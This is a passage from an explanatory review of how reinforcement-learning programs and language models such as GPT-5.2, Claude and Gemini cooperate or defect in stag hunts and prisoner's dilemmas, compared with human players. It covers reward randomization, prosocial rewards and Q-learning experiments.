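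People also discussed payoffs more often with the AI, in 14% of their messages, compared with 5.5% of their messages to another person, which were often only a couple of words long. This may be because the AI wrote long messages about strategy and people responded in the same way, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that people think harder about a machine.

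## Do learning algorithms end up defecting?

GPT-5.2 usually began by cooperating, but it was trained on human writing, which includes a great deal about trust. Simpler programs learn only from the payoffs they receive. In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, gets a number called a reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. When two programs learn to play a stag hunt with each other this way, they often settle on hare, for much the same reason as the village of hunters who responded to the last round.

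### Following the reward

*Policy gradient* methods store a probability for each action and keep adjusting it in whichever direction raises the expected reward. Take the running example (R = 10, T = 8, P = 5, S = 1) and a program whose partner hunts stag with probability q. As the program raises its own probability of hunting stag, its expected reward changes at the rate

2q − 4(1 − q) = 6q − 4.

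This rate is positive only if q is above 2/3, which is p*. If both programs start at 50–50, the rate is −1, so both hunt stag a little less often. Once they hunt stag only 45% of the time, the rate is −1.3, and they shift toward hare faster until they hunt only hare. If p* were below one half, the same process would lead both programs from 50–50 to hunting only stag.

Programs often start from random probabilities instead. If both take equally small steps, they end up hunting stag when their starting probabilities add up to more than 4/3, which happens 22% of the time. *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) proves that when hare is risk dominant, the chance of reaching stag can't exceed 1 − p*², because two programs that both start below p* end up hunting hare. This limit is 56% in the running example, but only 2% if R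 = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = −100. Tang and colleagues also tested PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, on this last game and on versions with S raised to as high as −5. PPO rarely learned to hunt stag, and its success rate was lower when S was lower.

Simpler programs that just make an action more likely each time it is rewarded may also settle on the risk-dominant equilibrium, according to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025). When p* is exactly one half, neither action is risk dominant, so the details of the learning method matter more. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), which used such a stag hunt, two AI learners settled on hare, while most pairings with a simulated human player reached stag.

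### Judging an action by its average

Learners can miss the better equilibrium even when their interests are identical. *Mitigating Relative Over-Generalization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example in which two programs share every reward. They get 3 if both choose action A, lose 6 if only one does, and get nothing if neither does, so p* is 2/5. The game has three actions, so a partner choosing at random picks A only a third of the time, which is below p*, and both programs learn to avoid it. With only two actions, such a partner would pick A half the time, and A would be the better choice.

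*Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains that programs settle on a worse equilibrium because its actions earn more on average against arbitrary moves by the partner. Researchers call this *relative overgeneralization*. Early in training, many of those moves are *exploration*, the random trials a program needs to find out what works. A partner that is still exploring therefore affects the average the same way as one that will never be reliable.

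*Lenient learning* is meant to correct this. *Lenient Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a lenient program as one that early in training ignores low rewards caused by its partner's mistakes, and later goes back to averaging. One simple version keeps only the better of every two results for each action. In the running example, against a 50–50 partner, this makes stag appear to be worth 7.75 on average and hare 7.25, although the true averages are 5.5 and 6.5.

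Leniency reduces the effect of fear but not of temptation. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, the better of two results averages 10.25 for defecting and 7.75 for cooperating, so a lenient program still learns to defect.

A newer version of this approach makes programs risk-seeking, meaning they give more weight to an action's best outcomes. *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on a grid with two meeting places. One had a much better reward, but both programs lost 10 if one of them strayed. The other was safer but had a smaller reward. Ordinary programs often settled on the safer place, while risk-seeking ones were more likely to find the better one. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* proves that in large populations, sufficiently risk-seeking agents select a strongly payoff-dominant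 equilibrium.

Programs that are less risk-averse depend more on their partners. In *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), teams with little risk aversion learned to hunt stag and earned about 60, while very risk-averse teams hunted hare and earned about 20. When a partner's behavior became less reliable, the stag hunters lost a large share of their return and the hare hunters lost very little. A stag team could still lose half its return and earn more than a hare team.

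### Changing the payoffs during training

Tang and colleagues changed the game instead of the learning method. Their method, *reward randomization*, trains many pairs of programs, each pair on a version of the game with randomly chosen payoffs. In some versions, stag hunting is easy to learn. The method then tests every pair on the original payoffs, selects the pair that earns the most, and trains it further on the original game if necessary. A pair that has learned to hunt stag can keep doing so, because mutual stag hunting is also an equilibrium of the original game.

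If each payoff is drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the probability that at least one of N training runs learns to hunt the stag is at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ. Ten runs are enough for 99%, however low S is in the original game. If every run uses the original payoffs instead, the number of runs needed grows in proportion to (P − S)/(R − T). The method also found cooperative strategies in two grid games and in the online game *Agar.io*, where policy gradient had failed even with the best available exploration techniques.

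Reward randomization requires the designer to control both players during training, so it can't by itself get a stranger's program to cooperate. But Tang and colleagues trained another program against a varied set of the resulting programs, and it learned to cooperate or compete depending on its opponent. This requires a game long enough for the program to observe how its opponent behaves.

### Rewarding agents for each other's payoffs

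A program that learns only from its own reward ignores what its partner loses when left to hunt stag alone. Adding the partner's payoff to the reward makes that loss count. In the running example, this lowers p* from 2/3 to 1/12, the same drop as for hunters who cared about the average of both payoffs.

Yoshida and co-authors had shown in 2008 that the change helps when both players make it. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, asked whether it still helps when a designer controls only one of them. The reward of their *prosocial* agent is (1 − α) times its own payoff plus α times its partner's. In the running example, the agent's threshold is then

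p* = (4 − 7α) / 6.

The threshold is 1/2 when α is 1/7, and 1/12 when α is 1/2, which weights both payoffs equally. When α is above 4/7, stag is the better choice whatever the partner does. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in any two-player stag hunt, raising either player's α enlarges the basin of attraction of mutual cooperation. If even one player's α is high enough, learning leads only to mutual cooperation.

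A selfish partner can learn to cooperate because the prosocial agent's behavior changes which action gives the partner the higher expected payoff. Suppose both start out hunting stag half the time, and α is 1/2 for the prosocial agent. The prosocial agent hunts stag more and more often, while its partner at first hunts stag slightly less. Once the prosocial agent hunts stag more than two thirds of the time, stag has the higher expected payoff for the partner too, so the partner starts hunting it more often. The table shows how often two policy gradient learners reach mutual cooperation in the running example if they start from random probabilities and take equally small steps.

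| Agents with α = 1/2 | Random starts that end in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 22% |
| One | 72% |
| Both | 99% |

Peysakhovich and Lerer's simulations fit this pattern. In a stag hunt with R = 2, T = P = 1 and various values of S, one prosocial agent helped almost as much as two, though it did not guarantee cooperation.

The effect was less dependable in groups of five. Making one agent prosocial greatly increased cooperation when the other four played only with that agent, but had little influence when everyone played with everyone. In a minimum-effort game, coordination remained poor even when all five were prosocial, possibly because an agent that raises its effort alone does nothing for the others.

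Peysakhovich and Lerer also tested multi-step games, played on a small grid or as a version of the Atari game *Pong*. Prosocial rewards generally helped, but the benefit depended on whether the agents could discover cooperation. In one game, waiting for a plant to ripen gave both agents 2 points, while picking it early gave 1 point to the agent who picked it. Making one agent prosocial helped, because once that agent waited, its partner could easily learn to wait too. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent and hurt any agent that met it alone. One prosocial agent made little difference in this game, because the agent being chased usually ran into the stag before the two had learned to meet it together.

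### When the partner takes advantage

Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a selfish partner can exploit a prosocial agent in a prisoner's dilemma. With T = 12, an agent that averages both players' payoffs values mutual cooperation at 10, one-sided defection at 6.5 and mutual defection at 5. It therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner learns to defect, getting 12 each round while the prosocial agent gets 1.

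A prosocial agent can also lose out in a stag hunt if its partner doesn't learn. Against a partner that hunts stag one time in five whatever the agent does, the agent with a threshold of 1/12 hunts stag and gets 2.8 on average, compared with 5.6 for hunting hare. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend selfish play against partners that don't adapt enough. This requires the designer to know something about the partner before choosing the reward, and the partner's behavior is often uncertain.

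Later work extended prosocial rewards to games in which one agent gives up reward to help the others. Some methods reduce an agent's reward when it earns more or less than its peers, and others give its peers' rewards a fixed weight. These methods need access to the other agents' rewards, which a program outside a simulation rarely has. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) removes this requirement. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies the prediction to what it observes another agent going through.

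They tested these agents in three games. In *Escape Room*, some agents have to give up reward to pull a lever so that others can leave. In *Clean Up*, agents have to clean a river, for no reward of their own, so that apples keep growing. In *Commons Harvest*, they have to leave enough apples for the supply to recover. The best of the new agents earned more in total than ordinary PPO learners in all three games. In the first two, they did as well as agents that could see the others' rewards.

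The method works most directly when all agents have the same rewards. If the rewards differ, an agent estimates what it would have received in the other's place. The method also doesn't ensure a fair division of the work, and the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing. When Mohamed and colleagues had the agents keep a record of who had done well in earlier episodes, the agents took turns at the penalized role in *Escape Room*.

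### Q-learning and people in twelve games

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program has to learn how to respond to defection as well as whether to cooperate. Kasberger, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Cooperation*, compared people with *Q-learning*, a basic method that underlies many more advanced ones. A Q-learning program keeps a table with its estimate of the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the baseline version, the situation is what both players did in the previous round, so there are four situations and eight estimates. After each round, the program revises one estimate:

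new estimate = (1 − a) × old estimate + a × (payoff + δ × best estimate for the next situation),

where the learning rate a is 0.15. The program normally picks the action with the higher estimate. It also explores by choosing at random, but does so less and less often as training goes on.

Kasberger and colleagues took the payoffs from the experiment at New York University (T = 50, P = 25, S = 12, and R = 32, 40 or 48) and combined them with four values of δ to make twelve games. In each game they trained 1,000 pairs of programs, usually until neither program had changed its strategy for 100 million rounds, and then measured cooperation over another 1,000 rounds. The data on people came from earlier experiments and from 240 new participants in Düsseldorf and Potsdam.

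The table shows the average cooperation rate over all rounds. A program revises each estimate through purely random choices about 20 times at the baseline and about 1,000 times with more exploration.

| δ | R | Basin of Always Defect | People | Q-learning, baseline | Q-learning, more exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 1 | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 0.72 | 21% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 0.38 | 45% | 3% | 0% |
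| 0.75 | 32 | 0.81 | 19% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 40 | 0.27 | 60% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 0.75 | 48 | 0.16 | 68% | 31% | 27% |
| 0.9 | 32 | 0.22 | 36% | 9% | 0% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 0.09 | 80% | 39% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 48 | 0.06 | 89% | 66% | 81% |
| 0.95 | 32 | 0.10 | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| 0.95 | 40 | 0.05 | 83% | 55% | 85% |
| 0.95 | 48 | 0.03 | 88% | 60% | 91% |

People cooperated more than the baseline programs in all twelve games, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. In the other four, the gap was still 14 to 41 percentage points, but results varied widely from one pair of programs to another.

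Like people, the programs cooperated more when the basin was smaller and when cooperation was risk dominant. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Schaefer, 2022) found a correlation above 0.8 between cooperation rates among Q-learning programs and among people in comparable games. But the programs needed much better conditions than people did before they cooperated at all. With δ = 0.75 and R = 40, cooperation was risk dominant and people cooperated in 60% of rounds, while the programs hardly ever did.

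More exploration reduced cooperation in six games, left it at zero in three, and raised it in the three with the smallest basins. A partner that chooses at random can't reward cooperation or punish defection, so a program that faces many random moves may learn that defecting earns more. Longer memory did not help much either. With a memory of two or three rounds and baseline exploration, the programs still cooperated less than people in every game.

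The comparison is imperfect because the data on people include their early supergames, while the programs' results come only from after training. Since people learn to defect when cooperation is too risky, some of their extra cooperation in the hardest games may come from inexperience. Inexperience can't explain the gap in the easier games, where people usually cooperate more as they gain experience.

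People also changed partners between supergames, while each program had the same partner throughout. When Kasberger and colleagues rematched programs in groups of ten, the gap grew. Cooperation stayed below 10% except when δ was 0.95 and R was at least 40.

### A strategy people don't use

Where people cooperated often, they mostly played tit-for-tat or Grim. The baseline programs sometimes learned tit-for-tat but almost never Grim. Many learned win-stay, lose-shift, which returns to cooperation after both players have defected. With R = 48 and δ at 0.9 or 0.95, the most common strategy was *win-shift, lose-shift*, which cooperates only if both players defected in the previous round. Researchers had not documented this strategy before.

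Two programs with this strategy alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they cooperate half the time. The strategy became more common as δ rose from 0.9 to 0.95, which explains why the baseline programs' cooperation fell from 66% to 60% when R was 48.

Kasberger and colleagues think the strategy can arise by chance. While both programs defect, a program's estimate of the value of defecting may drop below its estimate for cooperating. If this happens to both at about the same time, both cooperate, receive R, and learn to cooperate after mutual defection. More exploration made the strategy less common, and win-stay, lose-shift replaced it as the leading strategy.

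Win-shift, lose-shift is easy to exploit. With R = 48, two programs that use it each average 36.5 points a round. A player who always defects against it alternates between 50 and 25 points, averaging 37.5, while the program averages only 18.5. So a program can end training with a high cooperation rate and still have no defense against a new partner.

The strategy disappeared when programs changed partners within groups of ten, and most of the remaining cooperation came from Grim. How a program cooperates therefore depends on its training partners as well as the payoffs. Kasberger and colleagues leave open whether more advanced learning methods would remove the difference between programs and people.

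### People playing against algorithms

In *Human and Algorithmic Cooperation*, Blonski, Eibelshäuser and colleagues (2024) had people and algorithms play each other. Their 1,847 online participants each played ten supergames with T = 120, R = 90, P = 40 and S = 0. Cooperation could be an equilibrium once δ reached 0.375 and was risk dominant once it reached 0.583.

Participants knew which of three kinds of partner they had. Some played with other people. Others played with an *imitator*, a program that copied the recorded choices of a person who had played with people at the same δ. The rest played with an *optimizer*, a reinforcement learning program that had trained against the imitator to earn as much as possible. The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round, excluding each participant's first three supergames.

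| δ | People with people | People with the imitator | People with the optimizer | The optimizer itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 41% | 26% | 10% | 0% |
| 0.55 | 53% | 30% | 8% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 77% | 65% | 57% | 100% |

The imitator behaved like a person, so the gap of 11 to 23 percentage points between the first two columns of cooperation rates shows the effect of knowing that the partner was a machine. People cooperated even less with the optimizer. That made sense at the two lower values of δ, where the optimizer always began by defecting, but not at 0.85, where it always began by cooperating.

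The optimizer opened with cooperation where the risk-dominance threshold predicts, although it wasn't programmed to use that threshold. Blonski and colleagues see this as striking support for the theory. However, the optimizer was tested at only three values of δ, so any threshold between 0.55 and 0.85 would fit equally well. It also learned from people's actual behavior, whereas the threshold assumes a partner equally likely to cooperate or defect. At δ = 0.55, the basin of Always Defect is 0.56, and 53% of people opened with cooperation. If slightly more people had done so and then played Grim, cooperating would have been the better policy even below the threshold.

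### Who exploits whom?

People may cooperate less with machines because they expect machines to defect, or because they care less about what a machine gets. The evidence in *Algorithm Exploitation* (Karpus and co-authors, 2021) favors the second explanation. In nine experiments, people expected an AI partner to be as cooperative as a human one, but they returned its cooperation less often and exploited it more.

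Blonski and colleagues' results on earnings point the same way. The next table shows average points per round when people played with the optimizer.

| δ | People | Optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 37 | 47 |
| 0.55 | 37 | 45 |
| 0.85 | 87 | 56 |

At the lower values of δ, the optimizer took advantage of people who tried to cooperate. At 0.85, people took advantage of the optimizer instead. The 31-point difference means that in at least a quarter of all rounds, people defected while the optimizer cooperated.

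Training the optimizer to maximize its earnings did not protect it. It had trained against an imitation of people playing each other. At δ = 0.85, 77% of those people opened with cooperation, but only 57% did so when they knew they were facing the optimizer. A program trained on how people treat each other may therefore cooperate too readily once people know they are playing a program.

This may be partly because people didn't care how much the algorithms earned. The experimenters kept the algorithms' earnings, so cooperating with an algorithm gave no money to another participant. People might behave differently toward a program that plays on someone's behalf.

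People averaged 87 points a round by exploiting the optimizer, slightly less than the 90 each side would have earned if both had always cooperated. People who played with GPT-5.2 without chatting also earned less than they could have by cooperating throughout, so some defection against machines may be a mistake rather than successful exploitation.

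## How do language models play trust dilemmas?

A language model can play a stag hunt without any practice. A researcher describes the rules, the payoffs and the results of any earlier rounds in a *prompt*, the text that the model responds to, and asks for a choice. The same prompt can produce different answers, so researchers repeat it and report how often the model cooperates.

A model that cooperates often may be responding to the risk, or it may cooperate whatever the risk. Researchers have to change the risk to find out which, because only a model that responds to it should cooperate less when S falls, p* rises or δ falls. Few studies change any of these quantities directly, and most that do so vary δ. None of the results below come from lowering S alone.

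### GPT-4 and its contemporaries

Akata and co-authors (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and other models play repeated two-player games. According to Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-4 tended not to forgive a partner who had defected once and did not respond to changes in δ. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, reports that these models did well in games that reward self-interest but worse than people in the *battle of the sexes*, where two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one.

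Refusing to forgive can be reasonable, since Grim does the same. But Grim is worth playing only if δ is high enough, and a player who ignores δ isn't choosing it for that reason. Two copies of GPT-3.5 behaved similarly in an experiment from an early version of the paper by Kasberger and co-authors. Anwar and Georgalos report that neither δ nor R had much effect. The two copies cooperated at high rates, mostly using tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation.

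### Does a longer game make models cooperate?

The most direct comparison with people comes from *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025), in which six models played a prisoner's dilemma from Dal Bó's 2005 experiment, with T = 100, R = 65, P = 35 and S = 10. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium once δ reaches 0.54 and is risk dominant once it reaches 0.67. Raising δ from 0.5 to 0.75 shrinks the basin of Always Defect from 1 to 0.31, so it should increase cooperation substantially. The table gives cooperation rates over all rounds.

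| Player | Exactly one round | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 9% | 27% | 38% |
| Six models, average | 16% | 33% | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 38% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | 63% | 65% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 31% | 48% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 13% | 3% | 23% | 14% |
| o1 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

People cooperated four times as often at δ = 0.75 as at δ = 0. Between δ = 0.5 and δ = 0.75, no model's cooperation rate rose by more than one percentage point. The models' average matched the human rate at δ = 0.75 only because one model nearly always cooperated while others nearly always defected.

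The second and third columns describe the same game, because a game with no chance of continuing lasts one round. People treated the two descriptions alike, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 38% of the time when the game was described as a single round and every time when it was described as having no chance of continuing. Zheng and colleagues suggest that any mention of a possible future round may prompt models to cooperate.

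*CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation between models, also found that cooperation in repeated games did not depend on δ, but it only compared values from 0.7 to 0.9, so all of its games were fairly long. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) used a wider range (0.1, 0.5 and 0.99) and found that most models cooperated more when δ was higher, though each setting had only five runs. The effect was clearest in *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The agents played a *donation game*, in which one agent can give up some of its own payoff to give another a larger benefit. They could also gossip about each other, which may be why δ mattered, since a good reputation is worth more in a long game.

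Models may detect what kind of game they are in without inferring what it implies. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes in a *public goods game*. Each of four players could put tokens into a shared pot that benefited everyone, though each earned most by contributing nothing. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, as people would. But they didn't stop contributing in a known final round, and their contributions stayed flat or rose over ten rounds, whereas people's contributions typically fall.

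Small models can fail to reproduce even a large difference in how often people cooperate. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) compared five small models with people who had played 100 rounds. People cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners (50%) than with a fixed one (28%).

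### Different providers, different habits

Larger and newer models respond more to what their partners do. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games, over 51,906 trials. Most games had ten rounds, and the models knew this. Cooperation rates in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models differed much less in how they competed or how many steps ahead they reasoned.

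| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | In round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 93% | 4.5% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 77.5% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2% | 1% | under 3% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro clearly base their cooperation on how their partner behaves. Both usually repay cooperation and rarely let a partner exploit them twice in a row. GPT-4's weakness was holding a single defection against a partner who had gone back to cooperating. The figures don't show how long Claude and Gemini would do this, because they combine results against all opponents, including programs that always defect and give no reason for forgiveness.

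The two models differ most in the last round, when nobody can punish a defection. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in round 9 but never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, while people typically cooperate in 10–20%. Affonso thinks the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but acknowledges they may just not reason backward from the end. Either way, a partner who expects them to cooperate in the last round can exploit them by defecting.

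Cooperation also changed between model generations, in opposite directions at OpenAI and Google. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. At Google, it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 57% for Gemini 3 Flash. Replacing a model with its successor may therefore produce an agent that treats partners quite differently.

These two trends are more reliable than some of the other comparisons. The nine largest models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial per game and strategy, while the other 16 also played against each other. The gap between Anthropic's small Haiku models (about 40%) and its larger ones (about 70%) could therefore come partly from the partners they faced. Different partners can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, because it defected even after its partner had cooperated. OpenAI's decline doesn't extend to all its models,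 since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time.

The 38 games include two stag hunts, one riskier than the other. But the overall coordination score, which ranged from 0.62 to 0.85, combines them with four other games, including matching pennies, where one player wins only if the other loses. The score is therefore weak evidence of how models respond to risk in a stag hunt.

### When the other agent is similar

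In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. In the prompt, they told each model to maximize its own points and gave a percentage for how similar the other agent's reasoning was to its own. They varied this percentage, and each model answered ten times at every level.

When the prompt didn't mention similarity, all the models except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time. Six of the nine, including Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro, always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but never at 100%, where some of its answers included the argument that two identical reasoners would both see that defection has the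 higher payoff.

The models that switched often treated the percentage as the probability that the other agent would make the same choice they did. If that probability is X, and the other agent otherwise defects, cooperating gives 2X on average and defecting gives 1, so cooperating is better when X is above one half. This reasoning is controversial because the model's choice doesn't cause the other agent to do anything. Proponents of *evidential decision theory* accept it because they treat your own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do, while proponents of *causal decision theory* reject it and recommend defection.

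Changing the payoffs showed that some models were doing this calculation. Kundu and colleagues gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other cooperated, which raised R to 5 and T to 6. Defecting still pays 1 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so the extra points shouldn't matter to players who choose independently. But for players who reason from similarity, cooperation becomes worthwhile at 20% similarity instead of 50%. In this version and one with 7 extra points, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma cooperated almost fully from about 10–30% similarity. Multiplying every payoff by 3 or 10 leaves the threshold at 50%, and it had little effect on the models' choices.

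Five of the models also played a stag hunt. They hunted stag often when the prompt didn't mention similarity, and less often when it gave a low similarity score. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted to the widest range of scores. It hunted stag less often at any score below 80% than with no score, though never less than half the time. This fits the belief threshold if a low score makes a partner harder to predict, and it resembles how students in Stockholm responded to partners labeled "low". It is the clearest evidence here that doubt about a partner affects how models play a stag hunt, although there were only ten answers per score.

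The models were much worse at judging whether the score meant anything. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt explained that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek and Gemma recognized that such a score was worthless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. Someone could therefore exploit a model by inventing a high score.

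Even when the scores were genuine, the models' results depended heavily on what the scores were based on. Mutual defection earns 1 point and mutual cooperation earns 2. The models averaged 1.73 points when the score was based on their agreement on moral questions, but only 1.02 when it was based on their answers to a very hard exam, on which they agreed much less.

### Attack or wait

The prisoner's dilemma can also represent two states that fear a surprise attack. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had agents choose in each period between attacking and waiting. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent were attacking while the other waited, both waiting, both attacking, and waiting while the other attacked. Any attack ended the game, so tit-for-tat offered no protection because an agent attacked while waiting could not respond.

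GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played 20 games in each of four versions, 320 games in all. Every agent played against copies of the same model.

| Version | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown length | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown length | 81% |
| Two agents, ten periods known in advance | 100% |
| Two agents with public messages, unknown length | 42.5% |

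Almost all wars in the first version began in the first period. The agents' written reasoning was divided between striking first as a precaution and trying to keep the peace. The increase with a third agent may be partly due to having one more agent that could attack. The effect of a known ending is harder to explain as a habit, because the limit was ten periods in every version and only the agents' knowledge of it changed.

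These models therefore responded to the structure of the game, though some were much more aggressive than others. The experiment can't show whether they responded to the size of the risk, because the prompt ranked the outcomes without giving numbers. An agent couldn't tell whether being attacked was slightly or far worse than mutual war.

### A shared risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers in a game where six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. The target is 120 units, or 20 per player if split equally. If the pool reaches the target, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, a catastrophe wipes out everyone's savings with a known probability.

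When the probability of a catastrophe, r, is above one half, this game works like a six-player stag hunt. Suppose a player contributes either 20 or nothing, and the other five either all contribute 20 or all contribute nothing. The formula for the belief threshold then gives p* = (1 − r)/r.

| Probability of catastrophe | Average left if all contribute 20 | Average left if nobody contributes | p* |
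|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | no belief is high enough |
| 0.6 | 20 | 16 | 0.67 |
| 0.7 | 20 | 12 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 4 | 0.11 |

The five models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. In groups of copies of one model, four of the five contributed about an equal share at every risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, even though contributing then only cost them money.

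The original prompt encouraged this by calling the pool a "climate account" and saying that the group "must" reach the target, but contributions hardly changed when the researchers made the wording neutral. When they also told each model that only its own payoff mattered, most models contributed less at zero risk. With both changes, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk.

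Several models kept contributing the same amount when the risk changed, even though they understood how the risk affected the payoffs. In separate questions, they correctly identified whether reaching the target or contributing nothing would pay more on average, and changed their answer as the risk changed.

Huynh and colleagues also placed each model with five scripted partners. Some partners never contributed, which made the target impossible to reach, and the model could see this in the history. The best response was to contribute nothing, but no model did so consistently, and two kept contributing even after the outcome was settled. When two different models shared a group, one agent that held back in the final round could make the group miss the target if the others had contributed only their exact share.

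This result is more worrying than a high cooperation rate, because the models contributed even when cooperation couldn't succeed. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, in contrast, nearly always defected after their partner defected. The difference could come from the models or from the game. A prompt that gives a target and a number of rounds suggests contributing a fixed amount each round, which a prisoner's dilemma doesn't.

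### How closely do models resemble people?

Teo's review of 15 studies from 2022 to 2026 concludes that models are generally fairer, more cooperative or closer to equilibrium than people. The clearest figure comes from a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%. Teo could seldom compare the size of such differences because the studies measured different things and their abstracts often left out the numbers.

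The conclusion is less informative than it sounds, because being more cooperative than people is the opposite of being closer to equilibrium in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so almost any difference from people would fit. Two of the studies in the review's table had no human comparison, and most of the models it names are old. The newer models that Kundu and colleagues tested were less cooperative than people, and almost never cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without a similarity score.

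A matching average cooperation rate doesn't prove that models play like people, as the comparison at δ = 0.75 shows. A better test is whether models and people respond the same way when the game changes. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) repeats a human network experiment with LLM agents and compares individual behavior as well as group cooperation rates.

### What could make these results misleading?

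The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a model may recall the standard answer instead of working it out. Teo thinks this explains much of the difference between models and people, and proposes checking whether a model makes the same choices when the game is described in different words. Many researchers already replace "cooperate" and "defect" with letters or colors, but a model could still recognize famous payoffs such as 5, 3, 1 and 0. A stronger design includes games that have no name. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) covers every type of game within its class and finds that models pick the action that game theory prescribes 71–89% of the time. This suggests that they can do more than recite famous cases. The result is weaker evidence about stag hunts, where theorists disagree about what to prescribe.

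Wording can matter as much as the payoffs. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) gave three models several games, including a stag hunt, with different cover stories. GPT-4's choices depended more on the game than on the story, but this wasn't true of every model. Wording also affects newer models. When Kundu and colleagues described how different two agents were instead of how similar, Claude Haiku 4.5 always defected. Researchers can test for this sensitivity by keeping the payoffs fixed and varying the text. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) does this by running one prisoner's dilemma 30 times for each variation in the instructions, the persona and the way the prompt presents earlier rounds.

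Multiplying all payoffs by the same positive number leaves p* and the equilibria unchanged, but it can still change how language models play. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. Cooperation by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large varied with the scale, and also differed between English and Vietnamese. An experimenter who changes S should therefore include a scaled version of the original game, to check that the models are responding to the risk and not just to different numbers.

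Personas can also make the results hard to interpret. *LLMs as Policy-Agnostic Teammates* (2025) adds the line "You are risk averse" to a stag hunt prompt, so a model that hunts hare may only be following instructions. Gao and Raffo told each model that it was a human with limited ability to find the best strategy, which could have changed how it played. Running the same game with and without the persona would show how much of the behavior comes from the instruction.

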